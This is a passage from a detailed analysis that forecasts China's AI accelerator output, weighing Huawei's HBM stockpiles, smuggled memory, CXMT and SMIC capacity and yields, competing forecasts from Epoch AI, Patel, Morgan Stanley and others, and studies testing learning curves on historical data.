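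Epoch AI estimated how many of these memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei had received 80% of them, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight, for a total of 6.1 million stacks in finished chips. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have needed about 7.6 million stacks to make them. That would leave 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

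The number of leftover memory stacks is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors change it a lot. If the packaging yield was 70%, the leftover stacks would support about 150,000 chips, and at 90% they would support about 410,000. Changing Huawei's share of the stockpile to 70% or 90% produces the same range. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI spreads the use of the remaining memory over 2026.

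Huawei also can't use the old HBM stacks in every chip. Most are HBM2E, an older generation, with 16 GB each. The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 that uses HBM, needs faster 24 GB stacks. The old stacks can therefore only go into 910Cs, and a forecaster who adds all of China's HBM together will overstate how many 950DTs Huawei can make.

### Smuggled memory

Nobody has a count of smuggled stacks, so Epoch AI estimated the number from the published monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which analysts suspect of sending restricted HBM to China. It treated revenue above the normal level as HBM sales, divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that 80% of the resulting memory went to Huawei. By this method, smuggling in 2025 left enough HBM in the stockpile for 150,000 extra 910Cs in 2026, and smuggling in 2026 supplied enough for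 80,000 950DTs.

Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and the price it assumes is one reason. People familiar with the matter told Reuters in October 2026 that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the true price was three times what Epoch AI assumed, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

Other errors make the estimate too low, because the method covers only two companies, CoAsia and Faraday. Patel and colleagues think that this particular trade had stopped by September 2025, after they exposed it. But in June 2026, Wang and colleagues understood that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices and partner firms. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules, and the buyer removes the memory and repackages it with a Chinese processor. None of that would appear in the two companies' accounts. The evidence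 supports including smuggled memory in a forecast, with a wide range that extends almost to zero.

### CXMT's wafers

Once the foreign stock is gone, most of China's HBM will have to come from CXMT. The company started in 2016 with technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It licensed Qimonda's patents and, by its own leaders' account, obtained about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents. It also hired engineers who knew which parts of the design were worth keeping. Like Samsung in the 1980s, CXMT began with a process acquired from abroad. It then took almost a decade to make an annual profit.

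The usual projection of its HBM capacity comes from Wang and colleagues. The figures are for the end of each year.

| Year | Wafer starts per month for HBM | All CXMT wafer starts per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

The share of CXMT's wafers that goes to HBM is mostly a management and political decision, which a learning curve can't predict. Ordinary DRAM currently earns CXMT much higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. The company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, when nearly all of its sales were ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its share listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway. Borecraft's *YMTC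 and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a blog post and a weaker source, gives a much higher figure of about 60,000 wafers a month moving to HBM3. CXMT clearly has enough wafers to reach that figure if it chooses to and can get the extra equipment.

Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so only wafers started by about July 2026 count towards that year's accelerator output. If CXMT's starts rose steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 a month over the year, it would have started about 86,000 wafers by then, plus at most 25,000 in the last five months of 2025. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve would overstate the total as 360,000.

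At 500 dies per wafer (a round number for illustration) and the 25% overall yield, the 111,000 wafers would supply about 1.7 million eight-layer stacks. Epoch AI allocates 75% of CXMT's output to Huawei and adds a tenth as much again from XMC, a smaller Chinese chipmaker. With four stacks per 950DT and a packaging yield of 80%, that makes about 290,000 chips, fairly close to Epoch AI's median of 240,000. Using the year-end rate would have given about 950,000.

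### What CXMT and XMC had achieved by late 2026

Reported delays at CXMT suggest that even 240,000 may be too high. In late 2024, TrendForce relayed reports that CXMT was sampling HBM2 and would begin low-volume production by the middle of 2025. CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei by October 2025, with large-scale production due in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. Mujtaba then reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the start had slipped to the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its eight-layer HBM3 and might skip that generation.

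In June 2025, Liang and Li's *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap* put the launch of HBM3E, the next generation, in 2027, but at the end of August 2026 The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making small quantities. In October, Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. They put the yield at 20% to 30%, and one said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

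That yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had modelled for HBM3, but the two figures may not be comparable. Reuters described the yield as the share of chips that meet specifications, which could mean single dies, finished stacks or the whole process. If it covered only stacking and 35% of dies worked, the overall yield would be about 7% to 10%. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) and other accounts repeat the figure, but they rely on the same two unnamed people.

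Low-volume output that begins in November or December can't reach many accelerators before the spring. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping chips with its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Some of that memory may be Chinese, but it could also be imported.

Evidence on XMC is much thinner. Epoch AI's figure for it, a tenth of CXMT's output, is an assumption not based on any reported yield. Another possible contributor is YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, which expects to concentrate on assembling stacks rather than competing with CXMT on DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Fujian Jinhua, whose factory the 2018 sanctions stalled, makes HBM2E, but TrendForce judged in its *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) that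 its output was too small for much beyond testing and niche products. Huawei will also have to share CXMT's new stacks with other buyers. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* names Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Cambricon among the companies already evaluating them.

### How fast the established makers improved

Only three companies have made HBM in large volumes, so the reference class is tiny. SK Hynix's yields are the best documented publicly. The company began mass production of eight-layer HBM3E in March 2024, and about two months later an executive said that yields were close to its 80% target, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets*. Outsiders had estimated 60% to 70%, according to TweakTown. TrendForce cited a Korean report that put the yield of the through-silicon vias alone at 40% to 60%. A single step can't have a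 lower yield than the whole process, so these figures must be based on different definitions, or some of them are wrong.

Taller stacks could account for the apparent decline in SK Hynix's yield from 80% to Reuters' figure of 70% for 2026. If stacking caused all the losses at 80%, each layer of an eight-layer stack survived 97.2% of the time, and a twelve-layer stack would yield 72% at that rate.

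Samsung progressed more slowly, struggling to qualify its HBM with Western accelerator companies even though it was the world's largest DRAM maker and had free access to equipment. Still, Samsung and Micron both reached large volumes. By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% of global HBM revenue and Micron had 18%, compared with SK Hynix's 50%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Reuters.

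These histories make HBM yields above 60% plausible for CXMT eventually, but not in its first year. SK Hynix had already made several generations of HBM when it quickly reached 80%, whereas CXMT has barely begun. CXMT's own record with ordinary memory may be a better guide. TechPowerUp reported that CXMT's DDR5 yield rose from 50% at the start of production to about 80% by the end of 2024, and could reach 90% a year later. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues still suspected that yields on CXMT's main process were below the 85% to 90% that mature factories achieve, which fits the usual slowdown late in a production ramp.

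Engineers also get slow feedback on HBM, because a stack takes more than two quarters to go from bare wafer to final product. Even if CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get only 2.8 times as many stacks from each wafer, whereas the number of HBM wafers it produces is projected to grow twentyfold between 2025 and 2028.

### How Huawei worked around the shortage

Huawei made two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR, which entered mass production in early 2026, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 3.2 that TrendForce reports for the older 910C. The 950DT, due at the end of the year, has up to 144 GB at 4 terabytes per second.

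Huawei calls the 950PR's memory in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory that phones use. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for normal HBM. The difference matters to a forecast because CXMT was already making enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of chips when it had hardly any HBM.

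The slower memory suits prefill, the stage in which the chip processes the whole prompt before a language model starts to answer, because prefill mostly needs arithmetic. The chip then generates the answer piece by piece, and it has to read the model's weights from memory again for each piece. If each piece requires reading 100 GB, memory speed alone limits the 950PR to 16 pieces a second and the 950DT to 40. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

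Using slower memory in the 950PR, a prefill chip, let Huawei make far more accelerators than its HBM supply would have allowed. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR accounts for 750,000 of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory in 2025 and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. They were right that it reduces performance but underestimated how useful a prefill chip could be. Counts in H100-equivalents don't reflect the performance loss because they ignore memory.

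Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* describes a 950PR card with 112 GB of memory and 1.56 petaflops, below the chip's nominal 128 GB and 2 petaflops. Huawei may be selling partly defective parts at a lower grade, which would raise its effective yield, or it may have chosen a cheaper configuration.

Shorter stacks also reduce the number of DRAM dies needed per accelerator. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 have 96 GB of memory, which four eight-layer stacks would provide, rather than 144 GB, which needs twelve-layer stacks. At the yields that Wang and colleagues assume, the 96 GB version takes about 131 DRAM dies and the 144 GB version about 234. The same wafers would support 79% more accelerators, each with a third less memory.

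These workarounds have limits. Huawei's roadmap to 2029 contains no other chip with slow memory. LPDDR is also no longer cheap, and Wang and colleagues expect a general DRAM shortage to last until 2028. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

### Packaging yields and the tools China can buy

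Forecasts for China often include a packaging yield of 70% or 80%, but the two numbers describe different steps. Wang and colleagues assume a 70% yield for stacking DRAM dies into HBM, and Epoch AI assumes an 80% yield for joining finished stacks and logic dies into an accelerator. Neither figure comes from a published measurement. Since both losses apply, about 20% of the DRAM dies CXMT starts would end up in working accelerators (35% die yield × 70% × 80%).

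Yield losses compound in accelerator packaging as they do in a memory stack. If each part that Huawei attaches has a 98% chance of surviving, 89% of 950DTs (two logic dies and four stacks) and 82% of 910Cs (two logic dies and eight stacks) would work. Later Ascends are likely to have more logic dies. With seven logic dies and eight stacks, the yield would be 74%, so packaging yield could fall even if Huawei improved at every step.

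Sanctions do less damage to packaging than to any other part of the process. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. According to Epoch AI, the controls don't cover most of the tools for cutting, aligning and bonding dies. China can't buy etching machines for through-silicon vias from the American company Lam Research, but it can buy them from Tokyo Electron in Japan. Zakaria says two Chinese suppliers, AMEC and Naura, also make them.

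Zakaria found no restrictions on HBM bonding equipment, but Patel and colleagues count the machines made by Hanmi, a Korean company, as restricted. They think the restriction matters little, because a factory can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, however, warns that assembly capacity could limit HBM supply even if CXMT makes enough good dies. Materials may be harder to replace than machines. SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with a Japanese supplier, Namics, for the compound that fills the gaps between its dies, and CXMT could need years to develop an equivalent with a Chinese company.

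The controls do more harm at the DRAM stage. Zakaria expects that CXMT can shrink its memory cells for two more generations without EUV, as Micron did, but will then stall at around HBM4E. The base die is a problem sooner. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM4 base dies on logic processes, the most advanced at 5 nm or below. CXMT would have to use an older process or have SMIC make the dies. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's roadmap that the Ascend 970 will need memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by late 2028. If SMIC made advanced base dies for that memory, they would use some of the scarce wafers needed for the accelerators' logic dies.

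## Supply models and current forecasts

Forecasters who start from SMIC's wafer output conclude that China could make millions of accelerators a year, while those who start from CXMT's memory output estimate a few hundred thousand, plus whatever Huawei can build with old stock or slower memory. Other widely quoted figures come from Huawei's own plans or from deliberately generous scenarios. Few of these forecasts depend much on how quickly yields improve.

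### Huawei's targets

Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds (Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). The 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million dies. The projections include dies Huawei already had in stock and rely on its internal yield estimates, according to a blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc that quotes the same story. Much of that stock came from TSMC, so the projections give little indication of how many dies Huawei expected from SMIC.

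Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), reported in March, citing two insiders, that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of its newer 950PR chips during the year. Customers received samples in January, mass production was due to start in April, and full shipments would follow in the second half.

The schedule for shipping 750,000 Ascend chips in 2026 looks tight if a chip takes SMIC eight months to make. SMIC may have started many of the wafers in 2025, or the insiders may have meant packaging by "mass production". Otherwise, many of the chips will ship in 2027. Tom's Hardware expects even the full 750,000 to fall short of demand.

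Outside estimates also draw on these plans. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, half of them 950PRs, and it took that 750,000 from the reported target. Epoch AI notes that its median matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship, but the agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### Forecasts that start from wafers

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this forecast conservative, and it leaves out the factories Huawei is building for itself. They thought Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, so SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Huawei's output.

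Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers would supply millions of dies a month, which can't be right. At 80 dies per wafer for the 910C, 20,000 wafers would give 1.6 million dies even if every one worked. 3DTested repeats the claim as several million chips a year, which is plausible. At a 40% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply 7.7 million good dies a year, enough for 3.8 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

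Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei would make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. At a 40% die yield and an 80% packaging yield, that would take about 33,000 wafers a month, more than half of the capacity they project for SMIC. It would be possible only if SMIC moved many wafers away from phone chips. They think Huawei could accept this, because other Chinese phone makers can still buy their processors from TSMC.

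They describe their assumptions about yield and its rate of improvement as conservative, with yields below those of TSMC, Intel or Samsung. In their model, while memory is in short supply, a higher yield only lets SMIC make the same number of Ascends from fewer wafers.

Other estimates of advanced capacity are much lower, at least for 2025.

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
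|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | |
| *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* | 7 nm and below | 22,000 | 42,000 | | |
| Index.vn, on another Morgan Stanley report | 12 nm and below | | | 20,000 | 42,000 in 2028, 50,000 in 2030 |
| Wccftech, on another Morgan Stanley report | SMIC's wafers for AI chips | | | 18,000 at best | |

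Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives an even lower starting point. Two people said that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. One of them said the country also aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei Asia doubted that China could expand so fast under the equipment controls, as did an executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC.

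Part of the gap between 20,000 and 45,000 may come from definitions. Nikkei Asia's sources described output, while Patel and colleagues estimated what the installed machines could process by the end of the year. Forecasters also disagree about which process nodes count as advanced. But even estimates from one bank, Morgan Stanley, are unstable, since 42,000 wafers a month appears as its forecast for 2026 in one report and for 2028 in another.

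### Yields in a bank's cost model

*China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, gives the clearest published yield assumptions. It lists each chip's die size, dies per wafer and yield to estimate what the chip costs to make. The table adds the defect density that each yield implies under the Poisson formula.

| Chip | Die area | Assumed yield | Implied defects per cm² | Import markup on price |
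|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 666 mm² | 70% | 0.05 | 20% |
| Huawei 950PR | 480 mm² | 30% | 0.25 | none |
| Cambricon MLU580 | 650 mm² | 45% | 0.12 | none |
| Cambricon MLU690 | 650 mm² | 25% | 0.21 | none |

Chan and colleagues give the 910C a 70% yield, which would be remarkable for SMIC. They also add a 20% import markup to the chip's price, so they are probably treating it as a chip with foreign dies. Every chip in their list without a markup has a yield of 45% or less. The 70% is therefore probably TSMC's yield, not a measure of Chinese manufacturing.

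The 950PR figure is more useful because it covers accelerator dies on N+3, for which no insider has reported a yield. It implies 0.25 defects per cm², almost the same as the 0.26 used in the earlier examples. The MLU580's 0.12 is close to the best reports for N+2. The match is only mild support, because Chan and colleagues may have worked from the same rumours as everyone else and a cost model needs only a reasonable guess.

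Their cost model also shows why poor yields needn't stop production. The two logic dies in a 950PR cost about $690 at a 30% yield, and Huawei sells the chip for about $8,600. At a 15% yield, the dies would cost about $1,380, which Huawei could still absorb.

### Which input runs out first

Chan and colleagues' numbers imply about 35 good 950 dies per wafer. At an 80% packaging yield, building the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would take about 77,000 wafers, or 6,400 a month. Huawei's phone chips have used roughly 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month since 2023, based on the earlier estimate from Yicai Global's shipment figure. The two together come to about 15,000 wafers a month, not counting those for Cambricon, Alibaba or other companies.

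Because SMIC's cycle time is long, many of the wafers for 2026's chips had to start in 2025, so 2025 capacity is what matters. If SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month, Huawei needed a third of them and capacity was ample. If it could process 22,000, Huawei needed about two thirds, and the other designers had to compete for the rest.

Analysts may disagree about the bottleneck because it differs between chip designers. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI name HBM. Chan and colleagues expect a shortage of domestic foundry capacity to hold back Cambricon's 2026 revenue. Bernstein wrote in its report on Chinese AI chips, *中国AI芯片大报告*, that the limits in 2025 were probably foundry capacity and advanced packaging. Nikkei Asia reports that central and local officials help decide which designers get capacity and that Huawei gets the most. Huawei could then run short of memory while designers with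 lower priority run short of wafers. Forecasts for Huawei and for China as a whole may therefore need different binding constraints.

### Forecasts that start from memory

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, which they considered enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support a similar number of chips, about 240,000 950DTs, but the version of the 950DT it assumes needs four stacks, while a 910C needs eight. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would use 1.2 million stacks to make the 950DTs. Allowing for other buyers, that implies about 1.5 million stacks from all Chinese makers, a quarter fewer than Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT alone.

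Faster learning at CXMT could not by itself justify a forecast of 7 million stacks for 2026. By the previous section's estimate, only about 111,000 of CXMT's HBM wafers start early enough to end up in accelerators that year. At 500 dies per wafer, those wafers would make 6.9 million eight-die stacks even if every die and every stack worked. With the overstated total of 360,000 wafers, a yield of 31% is enough for 7 million. Epoch AI says that correcting for the timing cut its 2026 estimate for domestic HBM by a factor of four.

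The two models differ more on other factors than on Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei couldn't reach even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million by adding the leftover stockpile and the 950PR, so a change in chip design accounts for half of its total.

Revenue is a rough check on Epoch AI's chip mix. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At Chan and colleagues' prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $10.7 billion. The 320,000 950DTs would add $6.4 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI considers reasonable, for a total of about $17 billion. The $12 billion fits Epoch AI's forecast better if Huawei sells few 950DTs before the end of the year, though it could also reflect lower prices or fewer chips overall.

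The Substrate, which has also estimated output of SMIC-made Ascends, gives a 90% interval for 2026 of 25,000 to 200,000 B300-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI credits the B300 with 6.75 times the 4-bit throughput of an Ascend 950, so the interval is equivalent to about 170,000 to 1.35 million 950s. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million is towards the top of that interval. The eightfold range is wide but understandable, since capacity estimates alone differ by a factor of two and nobody outside SMIC knows the yield or the share of wafers that goes to Ascends.

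### Scenarios and market totals

McGuire's median case starts from the highest public estimate for 2025 and assumes rapid growth, to 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His aggressive case doubles both numbers, to 2 million and 4 million. Neither case is based on a model of wafers, yields or memory. He included the aggressive case to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even if it did far better than analysts expected, so the 4 million figure is not a forecast for 2027.

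With the five-month lag, about 385,000 CXMT wafers count towards 2027. If the overall yield is 25%, as Wang and colleagues assume, and Huawei gets 70% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, there would be enough memory for just under a million 950DTs with 96 GB each. Doubling the yield to 50% would raise that to almost 2 million. McGuire's median case is therefore possible with a great deal of learning at CXMT, or with less if Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory. His aggressive case of 4 million would need slower or smuggled memory for about half of the chips even at the doubled yield.

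DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, the other vendors would ship about 620,000 of these. DIGITIMES names low yields and unstable HBM supply as limits, but its public summary gives no figure for either.

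The growth rate in the 2.12 million forecast implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 accelerators in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports 1.65 million for the same year, probably because its count includes less powerful cards. From that base, 2.12 million would mean growth of only 29%. Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* also warns that its headline figure covers a broader market than AI accelerators.

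JPMorgan expects shipments of Chinese AI chips to rise from about 1 million in 2025 to 5 million by 2028, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million*. Bernstein expects local chips to meet 55% of Chinese demand by 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and thinks the industry could have more supply than customers by then. AIgazine reports that Bernstein forecasts domestic production of $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, slightly more than the $88 billion it expects Chinese buyers to spend in 2028.

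These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast of China's memory supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, or roughly a million Ascend 960s. With the HBM it assigns to other designers, the Chinese total would be about 1.5 million chips of that size. JPMorgan's figure is more than three times as high, and Bernstein's $91 billion would buy 4.5 million chips at $20,000 each. Designers could close some of the gap by making smaller chips with less memory, which would raise the unit count without adding much computing power. The rest would have to come from slower memory, smuggling or a much faster expansion at CXMT.

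| Source | Published | Year forecast | Quantity counted | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2026 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM only | none given | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Huawei's plan, in Gulf News | 2025 | 2026 | 910Cs | 600,000 | none given |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 2026 | Huawei AI chips | 1 million | up to 2 million |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 2027 | Huawei AI chips | 2 million | up to 4 million |
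| Huawei's plan, in RTHK | March 2026 | 2026 | 950PRs | 750,000 | none given |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | 2026 | High-end accelerators from Chinese vendors | 2.12 million | none given |
| The Substrate | 2026 | 2026 | SMIC-made Ascends, in B300-equivalents | none given | 25,000 to 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2026 | All Ascends | 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | at most 6% of Nvidia's computing power |
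| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2028 | Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, in H100-equivalents | about 1 million | under 5% of Nvidia's computing power |
| JPMorgan, in ProPakistani | 2026 | 2028 | Chinese AI chips | 5 million | none given |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2030 | Huawei chips in an optimistic case, in H100-equivalents | none given | 12 to 18 million |

The choice of unit also affects Epoch AI's long-term numbers. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing power, Huawei's domestic output in 2028 equals 2.8 million H100s. In another Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply to it in 2028, which would raise its output to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

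### The September 2026 roadmap

When Huawei moved up the launch of the 960DT in September, it also scheduled a second chip, the 960PR, for the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The article gives no production volumes. At the same event, Huawei admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

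SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that Huawei's Xu Zhijun said capacity was too tight to supply even customers inside China. Huawei also cut its next linked system, the 960 supernode, from a planned 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts told SETN that this was because of shortages of capacity and HBM. Huawei may also have had engineering reasons, since larger systems are harder to cool and connect.

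Epoch AI made its forecast before this announcement, when Huawei still planned the 960 for late 2027. Releasing the 960DT earlier would probably lower the unit count for 2027 and raise total computing power, because Huawei would put its scarce HBM into fewer, stronger chips. The 960PR could have the opposite effect if it uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, because Huawei could again make many more chips than its HBM supply would otherwise allow.

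The delays at CXMT point to a lower total for 2026, because its HBM3E will come too late for most of the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI assigned to Chinese HBM. Excluding all 240,000 lowers the median from 1.5 million to 1.26 million.

### How much of the growth comes from learning

McGuire, DIGITIMES and JPMorgan publish totals without a yield path, so the effect of learning can't be separated from that of capacity in their forecasts. Bernstein attributes growth to better chip designs and the expansion of 7 nm capacity. The Morgan Stanley report covered by Index.vn is one of the few that state a yield, which it expects to rise to around 50%. That would be about 1.7 times the 30% that Chan and colleagues give for the 950PR. The Morgan Stanley report also forecasts that wafer capacity will grow 2.5 times between 2027 and 2030.

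For SMIC, the table of yields over three years gives a rough split between learning and added capacity. A 400 mm² die that starts at a 35% yield reaches 43% after two years of slow improvement and 54% at the average pace, or 1.2 to 1.5 times as many good dies per wafer. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow 1.8 times between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Learning would account for between a quarter and two fifths of the combined growth, measured in logarithms so that the two multipliers add. If China reached Nikkei Asia's fivefold target, learning's share would be a fifth at most. Shifting wafers from phones to Ascends could matter more than either learning or added capacity, but learning curves can't predict that decision.

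Epoch AI's memory model, with its five-month lag, counts about 726,000 CXMT wafers towards 2028, 6.5 times as many as towards 2026. The model lowers Huawei's share of CXMT's output from 75% to 65% over the same period because other designers compete for that output, so Huawei gets about 5.8 times as many wafers.

A million 960s with 192 GB each, twice as much as the 950DTs in the model, would need 8.3 times as much memory as the 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Each wafer would then have to supply 1.4 times as much working memory, or 2.2 times as much if each 960 carries 288 GB. CXMT could achieve this by raising its overall yield from 25% to 36% in the first case or 54% in the second. The increase could be smaller if CXMT also fits more data on each die. In both cases, extra wafers provide roughly 70% to 80% of the growth and learning provides the rest.

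The capacity part is itself uncertain, since it assumes that CXMT moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM by 2028.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 depends even more on capacity. It assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory and eight times the 4-bit throughput of a 950. Each 980 would be worth about four H100s, so the projected 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be about 3 to 4.5 million chips.

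Epoch AI treats HBM as the limit through 2028 and says its figures become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first. In the 2030 case, logic probably would run out first. If transistor density rises by 20% and extra silicon provides the rest of the eightfold gain, each 980 would need about 13 dies of 400 mm². At 50 good dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, which is generous for so many dies in one package, SMIC would have to start between 83,000 and 124,000 wafers a month for Ascends alone. Patel and colleagues expect it to have capacity for 80,000 a month for all its advanced chips in 2027. At a die yield of 59%, which SMIC would reach in three years at the average pace of learning, it would need only 49,000 to 73,000. Yield learning at SMIC makes little difference to forecasts for 2026, but in this scenario it could determine whether China has enough logic dies to use its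 memory.

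## How past forecasts compare with what happened

It's too early to judge forecasts for 2027 and later, but we can check older ones. Economists have spent more than a decade testing how well learning curves predict costs, and the forecasts were fairly accurate a few years ahead. Market data published in 2026 give a first count of the accelerators Huawei shipped in 2025. Forecasts of Huawei's output made when 2025 was already well under way differed by a factor of four, and yield accounted for hardly any of the difference.

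### Testing learning curves on old data

Researchers test a forecasting method by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the whole record, which is what Ha did with DRAM defect densities.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests cost forecasts against historical data for products ranging from transistors to beer. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how large the errors in such forecasts should be, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) does the same for forecasts based on Wright's law. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and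 colleagues, 2021) compares cost forecasts from models with those from human experts.

| Study | Technologies | Method | How error grew with time | Does it forecast volume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | Six formulas fitted to all earlier years | Square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year | No, production needs its own forecast |
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 | Random walk around a steady trend, fitted to six years of data | Squared error grew much faster than in proportion to time | No, unit cost only |
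| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | Wright's law applied to yearly changes | Almost the same as for the time trend | No, it takes future output as known |
| Meng and colleagues | 6 | Expert judgement against four models | Not comparable, since every forecast was for 2019 | No, some models take deployment as an input |

Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a time trend in which cost falls by the same percentage every year was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined cumulative output with time fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Irwin and Klenow also had difficulty separating the effects of cumulative output and time in DRAM.

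Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. To illustrate the size of these errors, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

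Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount on average, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks add up. Leaving out a correction for small samples, they expect the squared error of a forecast to be:

> squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

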